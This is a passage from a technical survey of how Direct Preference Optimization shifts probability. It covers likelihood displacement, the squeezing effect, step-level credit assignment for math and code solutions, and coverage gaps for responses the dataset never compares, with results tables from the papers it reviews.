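where $\pi_i$ is the token's current probability, $l$ is the rejected token and $\eta$ is the step size. Every other token's score rises in proportion to its probability, so the likeliest token gains most. The table shows one large step, with $\eta = 3$, in an invented example with four tokens.

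| Token | Before | After a push against D | After a push against A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 92% | 37% |
| B | 20% | 6% | 47% |
| C | 9% | 2% | 15% |
| D | 1% | under 0.01% | 1% |

Pushing down D frees only 1% of the probability, but A gains 22 percentage points, mostly from B and C. Pushing down A spreads probability over the alternatives. Ren and Sutherland call the first result the squeezing effect. In DPO, the upward push on the chosen response partly offsets this effect, and they acknowledge that it is more complicated in full responses.

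The experiments used models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, trained on 5,000 pairs from each of two chat datasets. They tracked the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, paraphrases and other text, and almost all of these fell. The probability moved to the model's most likely next token at each position in the chosen response. The summed log-probability of those tokens rose from −113 to −63 nats in eight passes through the data. A model that puts so much probability on its most likely tokens can start repeating phrases.

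Ren and Sutherland therefore ran SFT on the rejected responses as well as the chosen ones before DPO, so that DPO would no longer be lowering the probability of text that was already unlikely. With ChatGPT as judge, the resulting model won 47% of comparisons with an ordinary SFT model before DPO, and 69% after both models had four passes of DPO. With Claude as judge, its win rate rose from 47% to 60%. The experiment covered only chat, and applying the method to math would mean first teaching a model wrong solutions.

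### Which pairs are dangerous?

In both explanations, the fall comes from pushing down the rejected response, but they have conflicting implications for the choice of data. If squeezing is the main problem, the rejected response should be something the model would plausibly write, which favours on-policy pairs. But Razin and colleagues got their worst result with such pairs. Two answers from the same model tend to share its style and habits, so sampling both may reduce squeezing while making their hidden vectors more similar.

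The explanations also differ over where the probability goes. Ren and Sutherland expect it to move to tokens that the model already favours. In Razin and colleagues' analysis, it also depends on the direction of the token vectors, so training on a comparison between "No" and "Never" can raise the probability of "Yes". Yan and colleagues expect it to spread across responses outside the dataset.

*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images and text, attributes the fall to rejected answers that are too easy to tell from the chosen one. The loss on these pairs is already small, but the updates that lower the rejected answer's probability can remain large and noisy. Removing only the pairs whose two answers are most similar would leave all of these in the dataset.

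Yan and colleagues tested how the source of the training responses affects performance on math. They trained two Baichuan2 models on pairs in which the chosen and rejected responses each came either from the model being trained or from an outside source. The outside chosen responses were the dataset's own solutions, and the outside rejected ones came from Qwen1.5-7B, a weaker model. GPT-4 graded the trained models' answers, and the table shows the share that received full marks, averaged over two test sets.

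| Chosen response from | Rejected response from | 13B model | 33B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | Before DPO | 32.2% | 44.5% |
| Model itself | Model itself | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Dataset | Model itself | 32.9% | 44.2% |
| Model itself | Qwen1.5-7B | 28.3% | 44.5% |
| Dataset | Qwen1.5-7B | 26.8% | 46.6% |

Preference pairs worked best at both model sizes when the model had written both responses. On the 13B model, using rejected responses from Qwen pushed performance below the starting point, as the squeezing effect would predict. The 33B model improved by 2 points when both responses came from other sources, which doesn't fit that pattern. The common practice of pairing a textbook solution with the model's own mistake gave almost no benefit at either size.

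Their theoretical explanation is less convincing. They point out that the gradient with respect to the rejected response's probability grows without limit as that probability approaches zero, while the gradient for the chosen response shrinks. But training acts on these probabilities through log-probabilities, and DPO's gradients with respect to the two log-probabilities are equal in size. The imbalance by itself therefore doesn't show that DPO stops pushing the chosen response's probability up.

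### Why math and code are exposed

In open-ended conversation, many responses similar to the chosen one are also acceptable, so probability that moves away from the chosen response will often go to another acceptable one. But a solution that differs from a correct one by a single digit is usually wrong, and one changed operator can make a program fail its tests. Wrong solutions also tend to share their set-up, notation and many valid steps with correct ones, so training against a wrong solution also lowers the probability of text that a correct one needs. Preference pairs that compare single steps can avoid some of this. Because a correct answer always beats a wrong one, there is no finite DPO margin at which training would stop pushing down the wrong solution.

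A fall in a correct solution's log-probability does not necessarily mean that accuracy has fallen. There are many ways to write out a correct solution, and accuracy depends on their total probability. A model that solves a problem half the time may give any particular solution a probability of $e^{-40}$. If the recorded solution becomes 7 times less likely while other correct solutions become more likely, accuracy can rise.

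Math pairs also have an advantage over the refusal pairs, because a correct and an incorrect solution differ in the property that matters. When Razin and colleagues ranked their refusal data by length-normalised CHES score, pairs with one refusal and one harmful answer tended to score lower than pairs of two refusals or two harmful answers. However, the hidden vectors of a correct and an incorrect solution may still be close, and Razin and colleagues didn't test math or code.

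### Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization

The best-known evidence that displacement matters in math comes from Pang, Yuan and colleagues' *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024). They started with Llama-2-70B-Chat and the roughly 7,500 training problems in GSM8K. In each round, they generated 30 solutions per problem with the current model and sorted them into correct and incorrect by checking the final answer. They added the dataset's human-written solution to the correct ones so that every problem had a chosen response. They then paired correct solutions with incorrect ones, making up to 10 pairs per problem and 55,000 to 60,000 in all.

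They then trained on the pairs with DPO plus a likelihood term:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\,\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|},$$

where $|y_w|$ is the number of tokens in the chosen solution and $\alpha$ was 1. The model from each round served as the reference model for the next and wrote its training data.

DPO pushes up the chosen response's log-probability with a strength of $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$, which shrinks as the margin $m$ grows. At $\beta = 0.1$, this strength is 0.05 at the start, 0.005 at a margin of 3 and 0.0007 at a margin of 5. The likelihood term adds a constant 0.005 for a 200-token solution, so it is a minor addition at first but becomes the main upward push once the margin is large.

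| Training | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (Llama-2-70B-Chat) | 55.6% |
| Plain DPO | 61.8% |
| SFT on the chosen solutions, then plain DPO | 60.3% |
| SFT on the human-written solutions | 63.5% |
| SFT on the chosen solutions | 65.2% |
| DPO with the likelihood term, 1 round | 73.1% |
| 2 rounds | 78.0% |
| 3 rounds | 81.1% |
| 4 rounds | 81.6% |

Plain DPO improved the model, but by less than SFT on the chosen solutions. Training on the same pairs with the likelihood term added gained another 11.3 points. Pang and colleagues also found that plain DPO made the chosen solutions less likely, particularly when training started from an SFT model. Adding the likelihood term made them more likely. The margin between chosen and rejected solutions grew in both cases. SFT alone raised the log-probability of the rejected solutions almost as much as that of the chosen ones.

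The comparison is strong evidence that the likelihood term helps in this setting, but weaker evidence that displacement caused plain DPO's shortfall. The term changes the log-probabilities and also trains the model to imitate correct solutions, so either effect could explain the gain. Imitation before DPO clearly isn't enough, since DPO from the SFT model reached only 60.3%. But plain DPO raised accuracy by 6 points while its chosen solutions lost probability, so displacement did not cancel all the benefit.

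The later rounds helped for a different reason, which appears to be their new solutions. Doubling the number of pairs in the first round gave an accuracy of 74.8%, while a second round with new solutions gave 78.0%. All four rounds used the same problems, and the improvement shrank from 17.5 points in the first to 0.5 in the fourth. Accuracy with a majority vote over 32 samples rose from 70.7% to 88.7% over the four rounds. The same method raised Llama-2-70B-Chat from 12.5% to 20.8% on the harder MATH problems.

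Newer models don't always need the extra term to beat SFT. On Qwen3-4B-Base, plain DPO did so clearly in the *Future Policy Approximation* experiments.

### Penalties on the chosen response's fall

DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in the *Smaug* paper, penalises the chosen response only when it drops below its reference probability. In terms of the gains $g$, the margin becomes

$$m = \beta\big[g(y_w) - g(y_l) - \lambda \max(0,\, -g(y_w))\big].$$

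With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 5$, if the chosen response's log-probability falls by 2 nats and the rejected response's falls by 12, the margin is now $0.1 \times (10 - 10) = 0$, so the loss returns to its starting value of 0.693. If the chosen response's log-probability rises by 3 nats and the rejected response's falls by 7, there is no penalty and the margin stays at 1.0.

In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) compared this penalty and the likelihood term with their own method, N-DPO, which uses length-normalised probabilities and penalises any change in the combined per-token probability of the two responses. If the rejected response's probability falls, the chosen response's probability has to rise to keep the total constant. They trained three models on UltraFeedback and measured chat quality by length-corrected win rate against GPT-4,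 as well as the average change, in points, on seven multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense.

| Method | Mistral-7B: chat | Tests | Llama-3.1-8B: chat | Tests | OLMo-7B: chat | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.2% | – | 18.8% | – | 4.5% | – |
| DPO | 23.7% | −2.8 | 21.7% | −3.2 | 9.0% | −1.6 |
| DPO with likelihood term | 20.1% | +3.9 | 4.1% | +0.5 | 2.7% | −4.9 |
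| DPO-Positive | 18.2% | +0.8 | 15.9% | +1.4 | 4.4% | +1.3 |
| N-DPO | 25.5% | −1.0 | 25.0% | +3.0 | 9.9% | +0.7 |

The likelihood term that worked well on GSM8K badly reduced chat quality on two of the three models. One possible reason is that the chosen responses in UltraFeedback come from other models and are only better than the alternative, whereas those in GSM8K were correct and mostly the model's own. Imitating a response is safer when it is known to be correct. DPO-Positive protected the test scores but never improved chat quality over the starting model. N-DPO had the best chat scores throughout, although none of these tests requires a worked solution in math or code.

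### Losses that resist displacement

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace this fall to the KL penalty from which DPO is derived. They prove that the same DPO loss follows from a weaker optimisation problem, in which the penalty covers only responses in the dataset. Each response's share of that penalty depends on $t \log t$, where $t$ is its new probability divided by its reference probability. This function is lowest at $t = 1/e$, or about 0.37. If some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as those in it, every optimal solution of the weaker problem cuts the dataset's responses, good and bad, to about 37% of their reference probability or less.

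Their alternative, SquaredPO, replaces $t \log t$ with $(\log t)^2/2$, which is lowest at $t = 1$, where nothing has changed. The margin becomes

$$m = \beta\big[g(y_w)\,e^{-g(y_w)} - g(y_l)\,e^{-g(y_l)}\big].$$

Because of the exponential factors, a drop in a response's log-probability changes the margin much more than it does in DPO. If the chosen response's log-probability is unchanged and the rejected one's falls by 3 nats, the margin at $\beta = 0.1$ is 6.0, compared with 0.3 under DPO. The gradient weight is then only 0.002, so training does little to push the rejected response much lower. Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on summaries of Reddit posts and report less displacement than with DPO, at competitive quality. Their summarisation results don't show whether such a small gradient is enough to suppress wrong math solutions.

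In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) found that updates against a rejected response grow fastest in directions where the loss curves sharply. They keep the DPO loss but slightly perturb the output layer before computing each gradient, which dampens growth in those directions and adds almost no overhead. In tests on GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B, the probability of the chosen responses rose, and that of the model's most likely responses stopped rising.

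### Filtering pairs or using them differently

Data selection can prevent displacement without changing the loss. Razin and colleagues trained with standard DPO on only the 5% of their refusal pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores. They normalised for length because the unnormalised score tends to be higher when the rejected response is longer. Both filtering and adding a likelihood term prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering raised the refusal rate more.

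The filter discarded most of the pairs. Keeping up to 15% of them worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept. For hard math problems, where correct samples may be rare, discarding 85% of the pairs could remove most of the useful ones. The filter could also favour pairs whose solutions use entirely different methods over pairs that isolate a single mistake.

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* that difficult pairs shouldn't be discarded. Their method, MixDPO, runs DPO on pairs with a clear difference in quality ratings, then SFT on the chosen responses from the rest. On UltraFeedback, the SFT stage used 7,387 of about 61,000 pairs and gave better chat results than discarding those pairs. But a small difference in ratings isn't the same as a high CHES score. When ratings record only whether an answer is correct, every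 pair of a correct and an incorrect solution has the largest possible difference, so MixDPO would send none of these pairs to SFT, however similar the two solutions were.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, keep such pairs but don't use the DPO gradient on them. They try small random changes to the model, check whether each one makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and combine the results into an update. Because they check the two probabilities separately, a change that lowers both doesn't count as an improvement. They select the pairs by how close the two responses' likelihoods are, so the method can apply to correct and incorrect solutions alike. They report better chat win rates than existing methods.

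### When displacement does no harm

DPO often improves a model even as its chosen responses become less likely, and Im and colleagues found a likely reason. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, most tokens' log-probabilities changed by less than 2.5 nats during DPO, but the largest drop in a response was typically about 10 nats. A drop of 10 nats makes a token 22,000 times less likely, so the model will almost always choose something else at that point, whereas the same drop spread over 300 tokens would make each one only 3% less likely. The response is no worse if the replacement is a synonym, but if the original token was the right number in a calculation, the rest of the solution may be lost.

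Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, go further and treat displacement as routine and harmful only in some forms. It is dangerous when most of the lost probability collects on a single token, until the model repeats that token endlessly. They traced this collapse to a shift in the hidden vectors that is nearly the same for chosen and rejected responses. In four collapsing runs, the shift lowered the log-probability of both responses by 15 to 65 nats per token but changed the gap between them by less than 3. A loss that depends only on the gap therefore barely changes.

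Whether the shift leads to collapse depends on how long the loss keeps producing a substantial gradient. Li and colleagues take a margin of 5 as the point where the gradient has nearly vanished. Ordinary DPO adds up log-probabilities over the whole response, so at $\beta = 0.1$ it reaches that margin with a gap of 50 nats, or about 0.3 per token in their data. Their main loss averages over tokens and, at its usual setting, needs a gap of 42 nats per token. In their tests on Llama-2-7B, ordinary DPO never collapsed, even with three times the usual training, and a reward model scored its responses above the starting model's about two thirds of the time. The averaged loss made 99% of responses degenerate, and adding a reference model didn't help.

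The usual fixes only partly prevented this kind of collapse. In long runs with a related loss that ranks four responses, a single token still received 71% of the lost probability when a likelihood term was added, 78% with N-DPO's penalty and 81% with DPO-Positive's. The proportion of degenerate responses varied more, from 2% with the likelihood term to 18% with N-DPO's penalty and 24% with DPO-Positive's. Penalising the shared shift directly kept any one token's share of the lost probability to 20% or less.

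The margin between preferred and rejected responses does not show whether a model's own responses are getting worse. Across 17 of Li and colleagues' runs on UltraFeedback, the models that were best at ranking unseen pairs tended to write the worst responses, with a correlation of −0.78 between ranking accuracy and a reward model's rating of their output. On math and code, developers can sample new solutions during training and check whether the lost probability has gone to other correct answers or to wrong ones.

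## Assigning credit when a long solution gets a single verdict

A math solution can run to thousands of tokens, but an answer checker returns only one verdict, which DPO applies to every token. A response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, and DPO's gradient weight multiplies the whole sum, so the sound steps of a failed solution get the same downward weight as the faulty one. Working out which steps deserve the credit or blame for an outcome is called the credit assignment problem. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (Mohsin, Umer and Fox, 2026) points out that a solution with one arithmetic slip also gets the same label as a hopeless one.

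Correct solutions have the opposite problem, because training also reinforces any errors in them that didn't affect the final answer. *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (Setlur, Garg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. Betty has half the price of a $100 wallet, and relatives give her another $45. A model's solution includes a false line saying she needs $200 in total, but it doesn't use that figure and reaches the correct answer, that she is $5 short. An answer checker passes the solution, so training makes the false line more likely too.

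### A sign error in step four

Suppose a model has to solve $7x - 2(x-3) = 2x + 21$ (the answer is $x = 5$) and makes a sign error in the fourth of five steps. The table shows which steps of the failed solution DPO makes less likely.

| Step | Failed solution | Whole solutions compared | Comparison starts at step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $-2(x-3) = -2x + 6$ | Down | No direct push |
| 2 | $5x + 6 = 2x + 21$ | Down | No direct push |
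| 3 | $3x + 6 = 21$ | Down | No direct push |
| 4 | $3x = 21 + 6 = 27$ | Down | Down |
| 5 | $x = 9$ | Down | No direct push |

The middle column assumes that the chosen solution takes a different route, perhaps subtracting $2x$ from both sides before expanding the bracket. DPO then pushes up the probability of every step in that solution and pushes down the probability of every step in the failed one. Four of the five steps in the failed solution are sound, including the last, which correctly divides 27 by 3. The loss can fall without the sign error becoming less likely. At $\beta = 0.1$, a margin of 1 requires a gap of 10 nats, which could come entirely from the model becoming less likely to expand the bracket first.

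For the finer comparison, the first three steps become part of the prompt. The chosen response is "3x = 21 − 6 = 15" and the rejected one is "3x = 21 + 6 = 27". Both open with "3x = 21", so the gradient from those tokens cancels. Training raises the probability of the minus sign and 15, and lowers that of the plus sign and 27. The tokens between the sign and the result are the same in both responses, and training pushes their probabilities in opposite directions in two similar contexts, so some risk of displacement remains. The probabilities of other steps can still shift because the model uses the same weights for all of them.

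A shared opening would also cancel in a comparison of whole solutions. The main difference between step-level methods and ordinary DPO is therefore that step-level methods find pairs with a shared opening and leave out everything after the error.

### How repeated sampling averages the noise

GRPO with a final-answer reward has the same credit problem. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *InT*, point out that it reinforces or discourages every step of a response equally, depending on whether the response scored above or below its group's average. With enough attempts, though, training can still favour good steps over bad ones.

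Suppose half of the attempts at the equation make the sign error. Of these, 10% reach the right answer, compared with 90% of the others. The average reward is 0.5, so the correct sign gets an average advantage of +0.4 and the wrong one −0.4 (before GRPO divides by the standard deviation). An opening step that all the attempts share gets an average advantage of zero. A step's average advantage therefore reflects how much it changes the chance of success.

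Detecting a small effect takes many attempts. If a step raises the success rate from 50% to 52%, the difference reaches two standard errors only after about 5,000 attempts with the step and 5,000 without it. A long solution may contain hundreds of steps, and Yang and colleagues warn that the noise can then overwhelm the signal.

Training on offline pairs also averages out some of this noise, because a sound step can appear in both chosen and rejected solutions. But if a sound step appears mostly in failures by chance, every pass through the fixed dataset wrongly trains the model against it again. Online training samples new attempts, so chance associations can cancel out over time. Its updates also depend on how often the current model succeeds after taking a step, whereas offline pairs depend on how often the model that generated them did.

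### Step-DPO

In *Step-DPO*, Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024) built preference pairs that start at the first error. They had a model write solutions in numbered steps, kept those with wrong answers, and used GPT-4 or a person to find the first wrong step. The model then wrote several continuations from the last correct step. When a continuation reached the right answer, its first step became the chosen response. Since a right answer can follow a wrong step, some of these chosen steps also needed checking.

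This produced about 10,000 pairs, and training took fewer than 500 updates. Accuracy on MATH rose from 54.8% to 55.8% for a 7B Qwen2 model and from 61.7% to 64.7% for a 72B one. In a comparison with 5,000 training examples, plain DPO reached 55.0% on the 7B model and 62.5% on the 72B model, while Step-DPO reached 55.8% and 64.1%. The test set has 5,000 problems, so each score has a standard error of about 0.7 points. The 7B gain could be due to chance, but the 3-point gain at 72B is less likely to be.

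The source of the chosen steps also mattered. When GPT-4 wrote the corrections, the 7B model reached only 55.1%, which Lai and colleagues attribute to the low probability the model assigns to GPT-4's text. This may also partly explain why, in Oh and colleagues' experiments, a public set of single-step pairs did worse than whole solutions the model had written itself.

### Scoring every step

In *Full-Step-DPO*, Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025) replaced GPT-4 with a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. To train it, they sampled 32 solutions per problem and labelled every step of a correct solution 1 and every step of a wrong one 0. These labels have the same credit problem, but averaging helps here too, because a sound step that appears in both correct and wrong solutions gets a score between 0 and 1. Collecting the data took 8.5 hours of A100 GPU time. More careful labels,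 based on several continuations from each step, took much more compute and changed accuracy by only about 1 point.

The scores then set how hard DPO pushes on each step. For a rejected solution, step $i$ with score $r_i$ gets the weight

$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{-\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\gamma r_j}},$$

and for a chosen solution the minus signs disappear. Xu and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.5, which makes the adjustment fairly mild. If the first three steps in the algebra example score 0.9 and the last two score 0.1, each of the first three gets 17% of the downward push and each of the last two 25%. Half of the push still falls on the steps before the error, compared with 60% under equal weights. The weights also add up to 1 for each solution, so longer solutions no longer get a larger total push. That could account for some of the difference from plain DPO.

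The table shows accuracy on MATH.

| Model | Before | Plain DPO | Step-DPO | Full-Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 28.2% | 24.8% | 28.9% | 30.5% |
| Llama-3-8B-SFT | 32.6% | 23.4% | 31.8% | 35.0% |
| DeepSeekMath-Base-SFT | 51.7% | 51.7% | 52.9% | 53.2% |
| Qwen2-7B-SFT | 53.9% | 20.0% | 54.9% | 55.4% |

Full-Step-DPO did best on all four models, though its lead over Step-DPO on the two stronger ones was at most half a point. The collapse of Qwen2-7B-SFT under plain DPO is weak evidence about credit assignment, because when Lai and colleagues applied plain DPO to the same model, its accuracy rose slightly. Training settings are a more likely cause. Xu and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 0.05, which restrains the model much less than the 0.4 that Lai and colleagues used for Step-DPO at this size.

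### Error-prone segments in code

Programs don't come in numbered steps, but a model's correct and incorrect attempts often begin and end with the same code. *Focused-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used this overlap to locate errors. For each programming problem, the model wrote ten programs along with tests. An algorithm similar to PageRank scored the programs and tests together, giving more credit to programs that passed highly ranked tests. The method then used the tests that the top program passed to sort the other programs into correct and incorrect. It paired programs from the two groups, removed the shared beginning and end, and treated the rest as the error-prone segment.

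The segment largely determined whether a program worked. When a 7B Qwen2.5-Coder model continued from the correct version, 90% of its programs passed, compared with 3% from the incorrect one. Focused-DPO doubles the weight on this segment and ignores the end of the rejected program, so it doesn't penalise a correct return statement that follows a bug.

Each model's dataset had 5,000 training pairs. On HumanEval+, a set of 164 Python problems with extended tests, Focused-DPO raised the Qwen model's score from 84.1% to 87.8%. Plain DPO raised it to 85.4%, solving four fewer problems. On the harder LiveCodeBench, Focused-DPO raised the score from 31.2% to 33.9%, while plain DPO lowered it slightly to 31.0%. Focused-DPO also beat plain DPO on the other four models tested. Raising the segment's weight from double to five times normal lowered the Qwen model's HumanEval+ score to 76.8%, well below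 its starting point.

### Where the eightfold figure comes from

Setlur and colleagues asked how much it helps to train on wrong solutions as well as correct ones. They had GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro write new problems in the style of GSM8K and MATH, with solutions, and fine-tuned DeepSeek-Math-7B and Llama2-7B on sets of different sizes. They measured how test error falls as the number of problems grows, which gave them a baseline for comparing other methods.

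The first of these was further training on correct solutions alone. Setlur and colleagues sampled 100 solutions per problem from the fine-tuned model and kept up to four correct ones. Training on these worked as well as doubling the number of problems. But adding more correct solutions to the same problems eventually stopped helping, and on GSM8K it made results worse. They blame lines like the one about Betty's $200. When they inserted misleading steps into correct solutions, the model trained on them did worse than the model that had written the original solutions.

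Next they added wrong solutions. Plain DPO on pairs of correct and wrong solutions did not improve on SFT, even after they tuned $\beta$. For their per-step version, they took eight wrong solutions to each problem and had the model continue from every step to estimate its chance of still reaching the right answer. They cut off each wrong solution after the first step where this chance was lowest and used the shortened text as the rejected response. A model trained this way did about as well as one fine-tuned on eight times as many problems.

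The eightfold figure therefore measures the reduction in the number of problems needed. The gain in accuracy is smaller, because error falls slowly as the data grows. Setlur and colleagues found that error was proportional to roughly $D^{-0.15}$ on GSM8K and $D^{-0.05}$ on MATH, where $D$ is the number of problems. Eight times the data then means about 27% fewer errors on GSM8K and 10% fewer on MATH. The figure also leaves out the computation spent on sampling. With five continuations from each step, eight five-step solutions would need 200 continuations per problem.

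They also gave a theoretical reason for comparing steps. Let $Q_i$ be the chance of reaching the right answer after step $i$, and let $A_i = Q_i - Q_{i-1}$ be that step's advantage. If both responses in a pair share their earlier steps and the advantages determine the preferences, DPO has the same optimum as maximising the average of

$$\sum_i e^{A_i/\beta}\, \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

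over solutions from the fine-tuned model, where $y_i$ is now a whole step. In the algebra example, suppose the chance of success is 80% after each of the first three steps and 5% after the sign error. Steps two and three have an advantage of 0 and a weight of 1. Step four has an advantage of −0.75, so at $\beta = 0.1$ its weight is about 0.0006.

Most of the experiments used looser pairs than the theorem requires. They paired a shortened wrong solution with a complete correct one, without requiring the two to share any steps. In the algebra example, DPO would still lower the probability of the first three steps unless the correct solution started the same way. The experiments therefore support cutting wrong solutions off at the right place more than they support the theorem. *GPO* (2025) proves a similar result for per-step DPO and reports that a version of DPO focused on critical steps beat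 plain DPO on all seven scores listed, by 1 to 7 points.

### Wrong labels and expensive samples

Estimates of a step's value from continuations can be wrong. If a model usually recovers from a misleading step on the training problems, the step gets a high estimate and training reinforces it. Setlur and colleagues warn that this can create a feedback loop in which the model relies on the step more and more. In a toy path-finding task, they also found that per-step DPO did not help when it started from a model that SFT had overtrained. That model had memorised the training answers, so its estimates no longer identified the step that mattered.

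Finding the error by reading the solution can be hard. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) asks a model to find the first wrong step in its own solution, and notes that when the model has misread the problem, several steps can look fine before the error shows. If a judge picked the step where the error shows, the step that caused it would fall in the pair's shared opening, which DPO doesn't correct.

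Assessing individual steps takes more computation when solutions are longer. In wrong solutions that Yang and colleagues examined, more than 60% of first errors came after the 50th step. Sampling eight continuations from every step of a 100-step solution would produce about as much text as 400 full solutions. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes tree search as a common way to assess steps, but it also requires exploring and scoring many partial solutions.

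On hard problems, resampling may find no correct step. Yang and colleagues took 334 competition problems that a 4B Qwen3 model had failed 128 times in a row. When the model resumed from just before its first error, it succeeded 0.07% of the time. They then showed the model a reference solution and asked it to find its first error and write a single replacement step. When it continued from that step without seeing the reference solution, it succeeded 1.56% of the time. The rate was 0.17% when the model wrote the replacement step without seeing a reference solution.

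They used these replacement steps for SFT, with no rejected responses, and then applied online reinforcement learning. Together, the two stages raised accuracy on IMO-AnswerBench, a set of olympiad-level problems, by nearly 14 points.

On-policy self-distillation gives every token its own feedback without using continuations. The model attempts a problem, and a second copy that can see the reference solution supplies its own next-token probabilities at every point in the attempt. Training moves the first copy towards those probabilities. In *DASH*, Hou, Tang and colleagues (2026) weighted each token according to how the disagreement between the copies develops. For Qwen3-4B, this raised average accuracy on three math competitions from 63.6% with equal weights to 65.0%. They chose the best checkpoint using the same competitions, so both figures may be somewhat high. Self-distillation needs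 fresh attempts throughout training, so it can't run on a fixed set of pairs.

### Mistakes that the model corrects

Reasoning models often make a mistake, notice it and go back. In the algebra example, a model might reach $x = 9$, substitute it into the equation, get 51 on one side and 39 on the other, and then fix the sign. The final answer is correct, so DPO on whole solutions would raise the probability of the mistake along with that of the check and the correction.

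Step-level methods treat that mistake differently. A judge looking for the first wrong step would reject it. Estimates from continuations might barely change, because a model that checks its work usually recovers. If the success rate is 90% after the correct sign and 85% after the wrong one, distinguishing them at two standard errors takes about 350 continuations from each. Whether to penalise the mistake depends on the goal. It lowers accuracy only slightly, but it makes the solution longer, and a model that checks less carefully would be more likely to get the answer wrong.

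Step-DPO's pairs also end at the error, so they teach a model to avoid the wrong step but contain no examples of recovering from it. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) uses step-level preferences as only the first stage of training a model to correct itself. Pairs that teach recovery directly would need to include the sign error in the shared opening, followed by a chosen continuation that corrects it and a rejected one that continues to $x = 9$.

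## Answers the dataset never compares

A preference dataset holds only a few of the vast number of responses a model could write to each prompt. The DPO loss depends only on those few, so it doesn't limit the probability of any other response as long as the recorded ones have the right relative probabilities. Coverage is the extent to which a dataset includes the responses that the trained model might produce. Low coverage is a particular concern in math and code, where a fixed sample contains only some of the ways to solve a problem and very few of the ways to get it wrong.

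### Three responses and one comparison

Xu and colleagues, in their comparison of DPO with PPO, give a minimal example. A prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference model writes A and B half the time each and never writes C. The data contain a single comparison, in which A beats B. If the trained policy gives A the probability $a$ and B the probability $b$, the DPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \ln\left(1 + (b/a)^\beta\right).$$

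The probability of C does not appear in the loss. The loss reaches its minimum of zero whenever $b = 0$ and $a > 0$, however small $a$ is.

| Policy | A | B | C | DPO loss | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Intended result | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Bad minimum | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | Infinite |

RLHF with PPO rules out the bad minimum because it computes the KL penalty on responses sampled from the policy. A policy that gives C a probability of 0.9 would write C nine times out of ten, and each time the log-ratio in the penalty would be infinite because the reference model gives C a probability of 0. DPO computes its log-ratios only for A and B, so C never incurs a penalty.

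Real language models give no response a probability of exactly zero, so the protection is finite. If the reference model wrote C once in a million times, the bad policy's KL divergence would be about 12 nats, a penalty of 1.2 at $\beta = 0.1$. For the optimal RLHF policy to write C 90% of the time, the reward model would have to score C about 1.5 above A. A learned reward model could make an error that large on a response unlike any in its training data, but an answer checker that awards 1 or 0 could not, because its scores differ by at most 1.

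Xu and colleagues also prove that every policy RLHF can reach from a given set of pairs minimises the DPO loss, including policies that exploit the reward model's errors. Leaving out the reward model therefore doesn't avoid those errors, and the DPO loss also has bad minima that RLHF can't reach.

### From a bad minimum to actual training

Training won't necessarily reach the bad minimum, even though it exists. If the model kept a separate score for each response, an update on the pair A and B would not change C's score. If A and B started out equally likely, the update would raise their combined probability, so C would become less likely and training would end with A near 100%.

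The path is different if the reference model strongly favours the rejected response. In the invented case below, the reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 1%, the rejected response 50% and a third, unjudged response 49%. The model being trained again has a separate score for each response, and $\beta$ is 0.1.

| Gap (nats) | DPO loss | Chosen | Rejected | Unjudged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
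| 0 | 0.693 | 1% | 50% | 49% |
| 4 | 0.513 | 12% | 11% | 78% |
| 8 | 0.371 | 52% | 1% | 47% |
| 12 | 0.263 | 89% | under 0.1% | 11% |

At first, the rejected response loses probability faster than the chosen one gains it, and the difference goes to the unjudged response. Training for long enough would correct this, but stopping at a gap of 4 nats would cut the loss by a quarter and leave a model that mostly writes the unjudged response. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) finds that, as in the squeezing effect, a single DPO update can move probability to other outputs, especially ones that were likely at the start.

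Small experiments have produced some of this drift. Xu and colleagues trained small neural networks on eight prompts with eight possible responses each, using a dataset that compared only some of the responses. DPO raised the probability of one uncompared response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated uncompared responses, but PPO still found the best policy because of its KL penalty. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 500 unrelated responses on comparisons among half of them, and DPO made the other half more likely on average. If each response had its own separate score, plain gradient descent from a uniform start would have made that half less likely, so the rise probably depends on details such as the optimiser or the starting point.

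The evidence in language models is less direct. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) tracked the combined probability of the chosen and rejected responses during training and found that it fell steadily under DPO. Two long responses have only a tiny share of a model's total probability, so the fall matters only if many similar responses also become less likely. *Rethinking DPO* considers this probable, but the measurement doesn't show whether the responses that become more likely instead are better or worse.

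### Coverage everywhere or only near the reference model

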